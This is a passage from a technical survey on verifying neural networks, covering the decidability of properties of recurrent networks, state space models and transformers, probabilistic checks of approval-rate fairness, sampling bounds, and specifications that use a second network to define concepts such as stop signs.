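The first statement implies that a run that starts in the region stays there forever, so the second statement applies at every step. This proves G F (T < 25). Both statements are ordinary queries, one over a single step and the other over five. The proof that the car stays on the road used the same idea. However, someone has to guess the region, and a failed query rules out only that guess.

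A controller and a room form a loop in which one fixed function computes each state from the previous one. A recurrent network has the same structure, and Bollig cites a result by Siegelmann and Sontag that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, so none can decide for every such loop whether it ever reaches an unsafe state, if the loops can have any size and compute with exact numbers.

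### Recurrent networks and the correspondence problem

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, a fixed layer computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current symbol. After the last symbol, an output layer computes a score, and the network accepts the string if the score is high enough. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU units in its hidden layer, whether the network accepts at least one string.

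The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a set of cards, each with one string of 0s and 1s at the top and another at the bottom. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of cards, with repeats allowed, gives the same string along the top as along the bottom. Here is an example with two cards:

| Card | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 |
| B | 110 | 10 |

Card A followed by card B is a solution, because both rows are then 1110. For some sets of cards the shortest solution is extremely long, and no algorithm can solve the problem for every set.

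The next step turns each row into a number by writing it backwards after a binary point, so the row 1110 becomes 0.0111, which is 7/16. If every string on the cards starts with 1, two rows are equal exactly when their numbers are equal. Without this condition, different rows could give the same number, as 1 and 01 both give ½. Replacing 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 makes any set of cards meet the condition.

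Appending a 0 to a row halves its number, and appending a 1 halves the number and adds ½. Each card therefore changes the number p in a fixed way:

| Card | Effect on the top row | Effect on the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| A | p becomes 1/2 + p/2 | p becomes 3/4 + p/4 |
| B | p becomes 3/8 + p/8 | p becomes 1/4 + p/4 |

Both rows start at 0. Card A takes them to 1/2 and 3/4, and card B then takes both to 7/16.

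A probabilistic automaton can compute these numbers. It is a finite automaton that picks its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol it reads. Two states are enough for one row, and p is the probability of being in the second. For the top of card A, the automaton stays in the second state if it is already there and otherwise moves to it with probability ½, so the new probability is p + ½(1 − p) = ½ + p/2.

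Bollig then combines the automata for the two rows into one that accepts with probability

q = ½(p_top + 1 − p_bottom)

The acceptance probability q is ½ exactly when the rows are equal. Another automaton accepts with probability q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of ¼ only when q = ½. An algorithm that could decide whether this automaton accepts some string with probability at least ¼ would therefore solve the correspondence problem.

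The last step is to simulate the automaton with a recurrent network, using one hidden unit for the probability of each state. The difficulty is that the probabilities depend on the card, whereas the network's weights are the same at every step. Bollig solves this by splitting each state into several copies, one for each card that the automaton may have read last. In the example, the copy of the top row's second state for card A computes

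ReLU(½ + p/2 + a − 1)

where a is 1 if the current card is A and 0 otherwise. For card A, the result is ½ + p/2, as required. For card B, the expression inside is never positive, so the unit outputs 0, and the copy for card B holds the new probability. The output layer compares the acceptance probability with the threshold.

### What recurrent networks leave open to verification

The theorem rules out any algorithm that is sound and complete for all ReLU recurrent networks, even for the simplest property, and more complex properties can only be harder. The theorem does not prevent a verifier from giving correct answers for many networks, or for all networks in a more limited class.

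The proof depends on a single number that stores the whole input in its digits. A 32-bit number holds only about 24 significant binary digits, so the simulation fails on longer inputs. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a network whose hidden state consists of D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) hidden states. Such a network is therefore a finite automaton, so LTL and CTL model checking apply to it unchanged. But with 300 numbers of 32 bits each, the maximum number of states has 2,890 decimal digits, an extreme case of the state explosion problem.

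Other activation functions can have the same effect without limiting precision. One of Bollig's exercises is to show that the problem becomes decidable if the hidden units use a step function, which outputs only 0 or 1. A network with 300 such units has at most 2^300 hidden states, so a search through the graph of states always ends.

A user can also limit the length of the input and unroll the network, as with a controller. Another option is to group hidden states and check the resulting smaller system, called an abstraction. If the groups cover everything the network can do, a proof for the abstraction also holds for the network. But a counterexample may exist only in the abstraction, so the method is incomplete.

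State space models, a newer alternative to transformers, show how much depends on precision. Each layer updates its hidden state by a linear rule,

h_t = gate(x_t) · h_(t−1) + inc(x_t)

where x_t is the input at position t. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether such a model accepts any input. In their proof, the input lists the steps of a machine with two counters. The model adds up the increases and decreases, and checks that the machine finds a counter empty only when its total is zero. The result still holds if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because a counter needs no more than that.

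With a constant number of bits, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for models whose gates scale each number in the hidden state separately. To prove PSPACE-hardness, Alsmann and Lange translate any formula of LTL over finite words into a model that accepts some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Verifying these models therefore has the same worst-case complexity as deciding whether such a formula has a solution.

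### Transformers that can count or tile

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text. Each attention layer computes, for each position, a score for every position it can attend to, and combines their lists in a weighted sum. ReLU layers then process the result. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP also work this way, but their inputs have a fixed size, so questions about unlimited length don't apply.

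Theorists study several versions of attention, which Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, describe. They differ in how they turn scores into weights. For the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7, the result is:

| Type of attention | Weights |
|---|---|
| Softmax, which practical models use | about 0.01, 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 |
| Average hard attention | 0, ½, 0, ½ |
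| Unique hard attention, leftmost | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

A transformer needs extra information to distinguish a text from the same tokens in another order. Position embeddings, which are numbers that depend on a token's position, can provide this information, as can masking, which hides all later positions from each token.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer with average hard attention accepts at least one text. The proof uses a tiling puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles can be arranged in a triangle of some size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on, while following rules about which tiles may be neighbours and which tiles come first and last.

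The text lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer accepts the text if the tiles obey the rules. The position embedding supplies the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i, and two layers use these to compute each tile's row and column. Attention can then find the tile's neighbours. For example, the second tile of the second row is at position 3, and its neighbour in the third row is at position 5. The result still holds if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but the 2024 paper left open whether it holds for softmax.

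Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does, even for transformers with only two attention layers and no position embeddings or masking. Such a transformer's output depends only on how often each token occurs. If all attention scores are equal, each layer computes plain averages, and two such layers can multiply two counts.

Suppose a text contains a's, b's and c's, followed by an end marker, and has m positions in total. The first layer computes the proportion of b's. The ReLU units after it can write this number at every position that contains an a, and 0 everywhere else. The average of these values in the second layer is

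(number of a's) × (number of b's) / m²

Writing the proportion of c's at the end marker gives (number of c's)/m² in the same way. The transformer can then accept a text exactly when the two results differ by less than 1/m². Counts are whole numbers, so this happens only when the number of a's times the number of b's equals the number of c's. For example, with two a's, three b's and six c's, m is 12 and both results are 6/144.

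Products and sums are enough to express any polynomial equation, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions in whole numbers. Polynomial constraints on a network's real-valued inputs are decidable, so the difficulty comes from counts being whole numbers with no upper limit.

Fixed precision removes this difficulty too, because 1/m² eventually rounds to zero. The 2024 paper by Sälzer and colleagues considers transformers with a fixed number of bits and position embeddings that repeat after some period. If such a transformer accepts any text at all, it accepts some text of at most exponential length, since a sufficiently long text contains pieces that can be removed without changing the output. The problem is therefore in NEXPTIME, because an algorithm can guess a text of that length and run the transformer on it. The argument holds for both softmax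 and average hard attention.

Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable, for any type of attention and any computable position embedding. Deciding whether an accepted text exists is then in NP, if the size of the problem includes the full length of the text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 texts of 1,000 tokens, so a practical verifier can't try them all.

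### Transformers and LTL

Lin and Barcelo report that transformers with unique hard attention, masking and no position embeddings recognise exactly the sets of texts that can be described in LTL, a logic widely used in model checking. For example, no such transformer or LTL formula can pick out the texts that contain an even number of a's.

Bergsträßer and colleagues give an algorithm that translates any such transformer into an LTL formula of at most exponential length. This makes it possible to decide every LTL property of the texts that the transformer accepts. Suppose a spam filter should accept a text as harmless only if every opening quotation mark has a later closing one. Let φ be the LTL formula for this requirement and ψ the translation of the filter. The requirement holds exactly when ψ ∧ ¬φ has no solution, which existing LTL algorithms can decide. This is the same kind of uniform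 procedure as model checking, with the transformer as the system.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer of this kind accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for either problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

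The proof uses the ability of a small transformer to enforce very long texts. One of its examples accepts only texts such as

0000a#0001b#0010c#…#1111b#

in which a four-digit binary counter runs from 0 to 15 and the letters obey rules about their neighbours. At each #, attention retrieves the most recent earlier #, and the transformer checks that the counter has increased by one. The shortest accepted text has 96 symbols. With 20 digits instead of four, it would have about 23 million, although the transformer would be only slightly larger.

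The full construction writes many such rows one after another. To compare a cell with the one above it, attention retrieves the most recent position with the same counter value. The rows, each with exponentially many cells, can then represent a computer's memory at successive moments. For some transformers, the shortest accepted text has doubly exponential length.

These results depend on attention picking the most recent match. If it always picks the earliest match, the problem is in NEXPTIME, because the translation then needs only one temporal operator, "at some earlier position". Restrictions of this kind might lead to more practical verifiers, but the theorem covers only idealised attention. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, unique hard attention can express everything that fixed-precision softmax attention can, but they leave open how compactly softmax transformers can express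 the same things.

The table summarises when an algorithm can decide whether a model accepts at least one input. "Growing" precision means the number of bits increases with the logarithm of the input's length.

| Model | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, ReLU | exact | undecidable |
| Recurrent network, step function | exact | decidable |
| State space model | exact or growing | undecidable |
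| State space model, separate gates | constant | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer, average hard attention, strong position embeddings | exact or growing | undecidable |
| Transformer, softmax, two layers, no position information | exact or growing | undecidable |
| Transformer, softmax or average hard attention, periodic positions | fixed | in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer, unique hard attention, masking | exact or fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |

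### Model checking a program in place of the transformer

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, apply an existing model checker to C-RASP, a small programming language that approximates what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and counts at every position of a text. This one, in simplified notation, recognises balanced brackets:

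```
opens    = count of "[" so far
closes   = count of "]" so far
bad      = opens < closes
balanced = (count of bad so far is 0) and (opens = closes)
```

The program rejects the text []][ because its first three symbols include more closing brackets than opening ones, even though the whole text has two of each.

Every count depends only on its previous value and the current symbol, so Jiang and colleagues can translate the program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which each variable changes step by step. Kind2, a model checker for Lustre, then tries to prove that a condition is true at every step for every input, which is an LTL property of the form G(condition). For example, Kind2 can check whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether one accepts only texts that the other also accepts.

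Learning and checking a program together took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark. Because counts have no upper limit, even whether a C-RASP program accepts any text at all is undecidable, so Kind2 cannot always reach an answer.

The guarantee covers the program, not a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues learn programs from examples of accepted and rejected texts, using a random search that gradually improves a candidate. A program that agrees with a transformer on all the examples may still disagree with it on other texts. To extend the guarantee to the transformer, someone would have to prove the two equivalent, which is itself a hard verification problem.

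### Language models that generate text

A language model adds each token it produces to its input and runs again. Lin and Barcelo note that transformers used this way can simulate any Turing machine if precision and text length have no fixed limit. No algorithm can then decide in general whether a model will ever produce a certain token. The question is decidable if the length has a fixed limit. A user could then unroll the model like a controller, though each generated token adds another run of the whole network.

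*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a finite automaton that multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results, so it can assign a probability to every text. The method first rewrites a transformer with one attention layer as a recurrent network that updates the attention average token by token. It then runs this network on many texts and fits an automaton to the results.

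Both steps have problems. The recurrent network uses scores that depend on the last token, which it has not read yet. It could keep a separate average for each possible last token, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 50,000 averages. The second step needs a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Even if both are at most two tokens long, the table for this vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

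Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test that needs only samples of a model's output. It checks, with a chosen confidence, whether the probabilities that the model and an automaton assign to texts differ by at most ε, summed over all texts. The paper does not check temporal formulas, but a user could do so approximately after a successful test, because the probability of violating a formula can then differ by at most ε/2 between the model and the automaton. If ε is 0.02 and the automaton violates an LTL formula with probability 0.001, the model violates it with probability at most 0.011. Unlike an LTL model checker, the test can't rule out violations, and its result applies only to the distribution of texts that the samples came from.

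## Properties about probabilities and data distributions

A lender may require that its neural network's approval rates for two groups stay within 5 percentage points of each other. Whether the network meets this requirement depends on who applies as well as on its weights. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) argues that the basic question of verification has to change for this reason.

Traditional verification asks whether a model M satisfies a property P, written

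M ⊨ P

Engineers often add assumptions about the environment E, such as the roads and pedestrians around a self-driving car, and then have to show E, M ⊨ P. Clarke and colleagues made an assumption of this kind when they restricted the check of the Alternating Bit Protocol to fair runs. For machine-learned models, Wing proposes

D, M ⊨ P

where D describes the data, including data that the model has not seen yet. D could be a probability distribution or a random process that generates inputs. Wing (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, a lecture with the same title, still used this formula.

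### Which properties need a distribution

Wing assumes that learned models are themselves probabilistic. She writes that the labels on a network's edges are probabilities, but they are weights, which can be negative or larger than 1. A network with fixed weights computes a fixed function, apart from differences in rounding, even if it outputs a number like "80% dog". Her assumption holds for language models that choose each token at random, but that randomness is part of M, not D.

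Accuracy and approval rates are probabilities, so specifying them requires a distribution over inputs. Accuracy, for instance, is the probability of a correct label on a new input. Some kinds of fairness need no distribution. Requiring the same decision for any two people who differ only in gender is a relational property, which compares pairs of inputs and must hold for every such pair.

Privacy is a less obvious case. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a randomised computation A, such as training. For any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of results, it requires

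P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O)

These probabilities come from the random choices that A makes. The formula covers every possible dataset, so it contains probabilities but no D. It also describes the training procedure, not the finished network.

Wing's strongest premise is that a model only has to work on data the real world produces. Suppose we required groups A and B to have similar approval rates under every possible distribution of applicants. If the network approves one person in group A and rejects one in group B, a distribution in which only these two apply gives rates of 100% and 0%. Only a network that makes the same decision for everyone could meet the requirement, so a useful specification has to restrict the distribution D.

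Someone has to write down the data distribution D, and Wing points out that this may involve the same assumptions that went into building the model. She suggests checking D with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it. Until then, verification proves only that the property holds if the data follow D.

### Approval rates as a formula

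In the lender's formula, |P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)| ≤ 0.05, the probabilities now refer to an applicant drawn from D at random. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses a common alternative, which requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the other group's. Rates of 10% and 6% meet the lender's requirement because they differ by 4 percentage points, but they fail the alternative because their ratio is 0.6.

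NNL cannot express either version, even for one input with a uniform distribution. Its quantifiers can express that the network approves somebody or everybody, but not the share of people it approves. Grohe and colleagues showed that first-order logic cannot express integrals, and their argument also works here. Let group A have inputs between 0 and 1, and group B inputs between 1 and 2. Some ReLU networks approve only the applicants whose inputs fall in a few narrow intervals of equal width. For these networks, the two approval rates are equal exactly when both groups contain the same number of intervals, and no first-order formula can compare these numbers for all networks.

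The tolerance of 5 points doesn't make the property easier to check. If the network approves another 5% of group A, and the narrow intervals make up only a small share of each group, the property holds exactly when group B has at least as many narrow intervals as group A, so checking it still means comparing two numbers.

A specification language can simply include probabilities. Boetius and colleagues allow every property of the form

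f(p₁, …, pₖ) ≥ 0

where each p is the probability of some condition on the network's input and output. The function f can add, multiply, divide, and take minimums and maximums. For the ratio of approval rates, with B as the disadvantaged group, the four probabilities are

- p₁ = P(approve and B)
- p₂ = P(B)
- p₃ = P(approve and A)
- p₄ = P(A)

and the property is p₁p₄ / (p₂p₃) − 0.8 ≥ 0.

*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) proposes a single framework for verifying many models and properties. Weighted model integration takes a density, which describes how likely each part of the input space is, and integrates it over all points that satisfy a linear arithmetic formula. According to the paper, applying this to large systems still requires solving several scaling problems.

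In principle, such a framework could also handle quantifiers inside a probability, such as the probability that a random photograph has a near neighbour with a different label. Quantifier elimination would first turn "has a near neighbour with a different label" into linear conditions on the photograph alone, and integration would then compute the probability of the region they describe. If the distribution is uniform over a box and all constants are rational, an algorithm can compute this probability exactly as a fraction, so comparing it with a threshold is decidable. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), an algorithm can compute the probability to as many digits as necessary, but if it seems to equal the threshold, the algorithm may never determine whether it does.

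### Counting is harder than finding

An ordinary verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but the probability of a violation depends on all of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that all inputs are equally likely. It rounds inputs to a fixed number of decimal places, which leaves finitely many, and counts the ones that violate the property. In a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs violate the property, a "violation rate" of 87.7%.

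They proved that this problem is #P-complete. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the certificates for an NP problem, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Their proof matches each satisfying assignment to exactly one violation. Toda had shown earlier that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a solver for #P could decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. An algorithm that computed violation rates quickly could therefore decide NNL properties with any fixed number of quantifier blocks.

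For real-valued inputs, knowing the activation pattern no longer makes the problem easy, because computing a probability also requires the volume of the region where the pattern occurs. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing this volume is #P-hard if the number of dimensions can grow, even when the region is the part of a cube on one side of a flat boundary. Exact probabilities can therefore be hard to compute even for a network that is a single weighted sum with no ReLU units, although finding a counterexample for such a network is trivial.

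Marzari and colleagues compute exact violation rates using an ordinary verifier. For each region, they check whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If no input violates it, the region's violation rate is 0%, and if no input satisfies it, the rate is 100%. Otherwise, they cut the region in half and repeat the checks on each half. For networks with 64 ReLU units and two inputs, this took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, the method did not finish within 24 hours.

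### Solvers that bound a probability

A lender can check the property using bounds on the approval rates, provided they are tight enough. Boetius and colleagues compute such bounds with a version of branch and bound. Suppose a network approves a loan when income exceeds debt, and both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true approval rate is 0.5. The solver can divide the square of possible applicants into four equal boxes. Bounds on the network's output show that it approves everyone in the box with high income and low debt, and rejects everyone in the opposite box. The other two boxes remain undecided, so the rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Dividing each undecided box into four narrows the range to between 0.375 and 0.625.

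Each further round halves the gap. After ten rounds, the gap is below 0.001 and 1,024 boxes are still undecided. With five inputs instead of two, about a trillion boxes of the same width could lie along the boundary between approval and rejection. The solver therefore works on the most probable undecided boxes first.

On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the solver bounded the violation rate of an ACAS Xu network between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to find the true value, 1.43%. In another test, the solver checked the 0.8 rule for men and women on networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using a distribution fitted to US census data. With ten units and seven personal attributes, this took less than 30 minutes. With eight attributes, which allow 2.4 billion combinations,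 the solver did not finish in an hour. The number of units mattered much less, and with four attributes, using as many as 10,000 hardly changed the running time, perhaps because the larger networks' decision boundaries were no more complicated.

The method is sound if we ignore rounding errors in the probability calculations, and it is complete except when the true ratio equals the required threshold. If both are 0.8, for example, the bounds approach 0.8 from both sides without ever showing whether the property holds.

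Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, place the cuts more carefully by first running the network on sample inputs to see roughly where the boundary lies. The samples only guide the cuts, and a verifier still has to prove that each box is safe or unsafe. For nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, they got bounds 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart in 47 to 386 seconds, while a basic branch-and-bound method took more than two hours on each network. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, however, the gaps ranged from 8 points to an almost useless 65.

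Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on ReLU units instead of inputs, as the best ordinary verifiers do. They asked whether a network keeps the correct answer with a probability of at least 95% when small Gaussian noise changes its input. The table shows how many problems each solver settled within two minutes, using the better of Wang and Tsiotras's two versions:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras |
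|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits (ReLU Splitter) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on units works better when there are many inputs, but the resulting regions have slanted sides, so their probabilities take a long time to compute. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate these probabilities by random sampling. Their theorem that the method is sound and complete assumes exact probabilities, but the answers in the experiments could be wrong, with a probability below 0.01% in nearly all cases.

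### Sampling as a uniform algorithm

A user who accepts a small chance of error can also sample the network directly. The procedure is to draw n independent inputs from D, run the network on each, and compute the share p̂ that satisfies the condition. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that p̂ is far from the true probability p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep the right-hand side below δ, it is enough to choose

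n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this gives ln(2,000,000)/0.0002 = 14.51/0.0002, or about 72,500 samples. Halving the error quadruples the number of samples, while making the procedure a thousand times less likely to fail adds only about 35,000.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of weights or inputs, or on the activation functions, although each run takes longer on a larger network. SOCRATES's random testing relies on the same independence from the network's structure. The condition can be anything that a program can evaluate on one input, so a new property needs no new method, just as in model checking. The same runs can also be used for many properties. With about 107,000 runs, the estimates for 1,000 properties chosen in advance are all within 0.01 of the truth, with the same overall confidence.

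Sampling can also be far faster than more elaborate methods. Marzari and colleagues developed a randomised method that repeatedly discards part of the input space until an exact count of the rest is feasible. For one ACAS Xu network, the method took four hours to place the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% with 99% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,900 random inputs give an interval of the same width with the same confidence, and a computer can run a network of 300 units on that many inputs within seconds.

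For the approval rates, the lender would sample 72,500 applicants from each group. Each estimate can be off by up to 0.01, so a measured difference of at most 0.03 means the true difference is at most 0.05. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that are certain for high-risk uses. But a one-in-a-million chance of an unlucky sample is probably a smaller risk than a bug in a verifier or a mistake in D. A mistake in D also affects exact methods just as much.

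### The limits of sampling

If all 72,500 samples satisfy a property, the failure rate is at most about 0.02%, with the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. The property can still fail on inputs that are rare under D. Random images, for example, would almost never contain the sticker that triggers a backdoor, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of computation. It takes about 13.8 billion runs without a failure to show, with this confidence, that fewer than one run in a billion fails. A graphics processor could run a small network that many times, but the same number of one-second driving simulations would take 438 years. Sampling dangerous situations more often and correcting for this afterwards can reduce the number of runs, but only if the user has some idea where the failures are. Solvers that bound probabilities don't remove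 the problem, since their bounds for the ACAS Xu network were still 0.6 points apart after an hour.

Sampling alone cannot handle quantifier alternation. To test surjectivity, a program could choose outputs y at random, but it would then need to find an input that produces each one, and a failed random search doesn't show that none exists. A complete verifier could determine whether such an input exists. Solving 72,500 of these verification problems, one for each random y, would estimate to within 0.01 the share of outputs that the network can produce, but it wouldn't prove that the network can produce every output.

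An estimate applies only to the distribution its samples came from. Suppose a network approves everyone with an income above $40,000, and half of each group qualifies. If a factory closes and a tenth of group B falls below that income, the group's approval rate drops from 50% to 40%. The network now violates the 5-point limit, although its weights haven't changed. A proof from an exact solver would also not carry over to the new distribution.

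Wing asks how a specification could require fairness on all populations "similar" to a given one. In a later version of *Trustworthy AI*, she cites an algorithm by Mandal and colleagues that trains classifiers to be fair across a class of input distributions. A verifier could define similarity by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If each group's distribution moves by at most 0.01, each approval rate also changes by at most 0.01, so a true difference of at most 0.03 between the rates stays within the limit of 0.05. To allow for sampling error as well, the lender would need to measure a difference of at most 0.01.

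This covers infinitely many distributions with one calculation, but the lender still has to know that the population will change so little. In the factory example, group B's distribution moves by 0.1. Past data cannot show how much a population will change. Even measuring a past change is difficult when applicants have many attributes, because without further assumptions about the distributions, the number of samples required grows with the number of possible inputs.

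## Properties that depend on what an input means

The last of the nine test properties requires a car's network to brake at stop signs:

∀x (x shows a stop sign → N(x) = brake)

Expressing "x shows a stop sign" as a condition on pixels would require describing the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) consider this extremely hard, if not impossible. They add that anyone who had such a description could program a detector from it and would not need machine learning.

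### Could a formula define "stop sign"?

The argument doesn't rule out such a formula. If g is a ReLU network trained to detect stop signs, then "g(x) = yes" is already a formula of NNL, and replacing g with the arithmetic it performs turns it into a condition on pixels. But we lack a reason to believe that this condition is true of exactly the images in which people would see a stop sign.

The argument also assumes that any definition could serve as a detector. That is true of a formula without quantifiers, because a program can simply evaluate it on an image. But a definition can instead describe how images arise. Suppose a program R draws the camera image of any scene s, where a scene is a list of objects with their types and positions. Then x shows a stop sign if

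∃s (s contains a visible stop sign ∧ R(s) = x)

Using this as a detector would mean searching through all possible scenes, so a trained network would still be useful. A verifier doesn't need that search, because it can check

∀s (s contains a visible stop sign → N(R(s)) = brake)

The scene description already labels the stop sign, so nobody has to define one in terms of pixels. However, the proof covers only images that R can draw, which may not include a photograph of a sign with snow or graffiti on it.

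Partial definitions are much easier to write. For example, let T be a picture of a stop sign, and let the formula cover every image made by pasting b·T onto a given photograph of a road. The brightness b ranges from 0.5 to 1. The pasted pixels are linear in b, so an ordinary verifier can check whether the network always brakes. With 100 positions and ten sizes, this takes 1,000 queries for each photograph. The result covers infinitely many images, but no tilted, shaded or partly hidden signs.

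A definition can also be too broad, such as "at least one pixel is red". A network that brakes on every image that fits this definition also brakes at every stop sign with some visible red, but it brakes at every tail light too, so no usable network would satisfy the property. Xie and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing for exact definitions written by hand, but not for partial definitions or those based on scenes.

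### Specifying the whole car

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed in 2018 which kinds of property had formal definitions. The table summarises most of their categories:

| Kind of property | Formal definition |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Several formulas, for one input or for all inputs |
| Relations between input and output | "If the input meets P, the output meets Q" |
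| Monotonicity | A formula, given an ordering of the inputs |
| Invariance, for example when an object moves within an image | A formula, given groups of inputs that should get the same output |
| Fairness | Many competing definitions, often probabilistic |
| Behaviour over time | Temporal logic |
| Assumptions about the inputs | Probabilistic programs, as a suggestion |
| Test coverage | Unclear |
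| Recognising what people recognise | Very hard, if not impossible |

Some formulas in the table also depend on what an input means. To state invariance, for example, someone has to specify which images show the same car in a different place.

For recognition, Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the system that contains the network. Their example is an emergency braking system, with the requirement

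G(car is moving → distance to other objects > Δ)

This is a signal temporal logic formula about positions and speeds, not images. A similar formula could require the car to halt before crossing any stop line.

The system's specification also shows which recognition errors matter. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 · 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. The network may therefore miss a sign 60 metres away, as long as it recognises the sign while the car is still at least 22.5 metres from it.

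To prove the requirement, however, someone still has to describe which images the camera can record when a sign is 22.5 metres away, which again takes a renderer like R or another model of the camera. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the system's specification, but they use them to decide where to search for counterexamples. They say these constraints are not a specification of the network itself.

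They also use rendering to define "semantic robustness", which requires similar scenes to give similar outputs:

∀s, s′ (s ≈ s′ → N(R(s)) ≈ N(R(s′)))

Moving a pedestrian by a centimetre may change thousands of pixels, so ordinary robustness does not cover the move. The survey described work on such scene descriptions as very preliminary.

### A second network inside the formula

Xie and colleagues accept a learned definition of "stop sign". Their language, NESAL, allows a formula to contain "specification networks", which stand for concepts that nobody can define by hand. If f is the driving network and g is a network trained to detect stop signs, the property becomes

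{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first line requires both networks to receive the same image, the second runs them, and the third is the condition on their outputs. All variables are implicitly under "for all", so the formula means

∀x (g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate)

As usual, combining f and g into one larger network lets an ordinary verifier check the property. The verifier searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs "left", "right" or "accelerate".

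NNL can express everything NESAL can, at least for ReLU networks, because an NNL formula can contain several networks. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can also declare both networks. NESAL's new idea is to use one of the networks to define a word.

Cordeiro and colleagues described NESAL as not yet implemented, but Xie and colleagues did build a prototype. They extended Marabou's input language to allow several networks and added a record of which variables belong to which network, without substantial changes to its core. They tested three kinds of property on handwritten digits and on ten types of German traffic sign:

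- If the specification network detects a certain digit or sign, the main network gives the image that label.
- If an image resembles the training data and the main network gives it a certain label, the network does so with high confidence.
- Two networks with different architectures compute nearly the same function.

For the confidence property, the specification network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. It usually reproduces familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small difference between its input and output suggests that an image resembles the training data.

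Five sets of networks and various tolerances and confidence thresholds brought the total to 2,200 tasks, each with a time limit of 30 minutes. For digits, the prototype found a counterexample in every task except one, which timed out. For traffic signs, it always proved the detection property and always found counterexamples to the other two. Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. The networks were also tiny. The largest had three hidden layers of 35 units, and the traffic sign images had only 16 × 16 pixels.

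All 50 detection properties held, which is surprising because they cover every possible image, including random noise. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains this. Another possible reason is that some specification networks rarely or never output "yes". If g always outputs "no", the property is trivially true. A user can guard against this by checking that g outputs "yes" for some real signs.

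The autoencoder made the counterexamples to the confidence property more useful. The two published examples found with it looked much more like real digits than those found without it, which were often random noise and never looked like a digit from the dataset. An autoencoder can thus describe roughly which inputs a network will receive in use.

### When both networks make the same mistake

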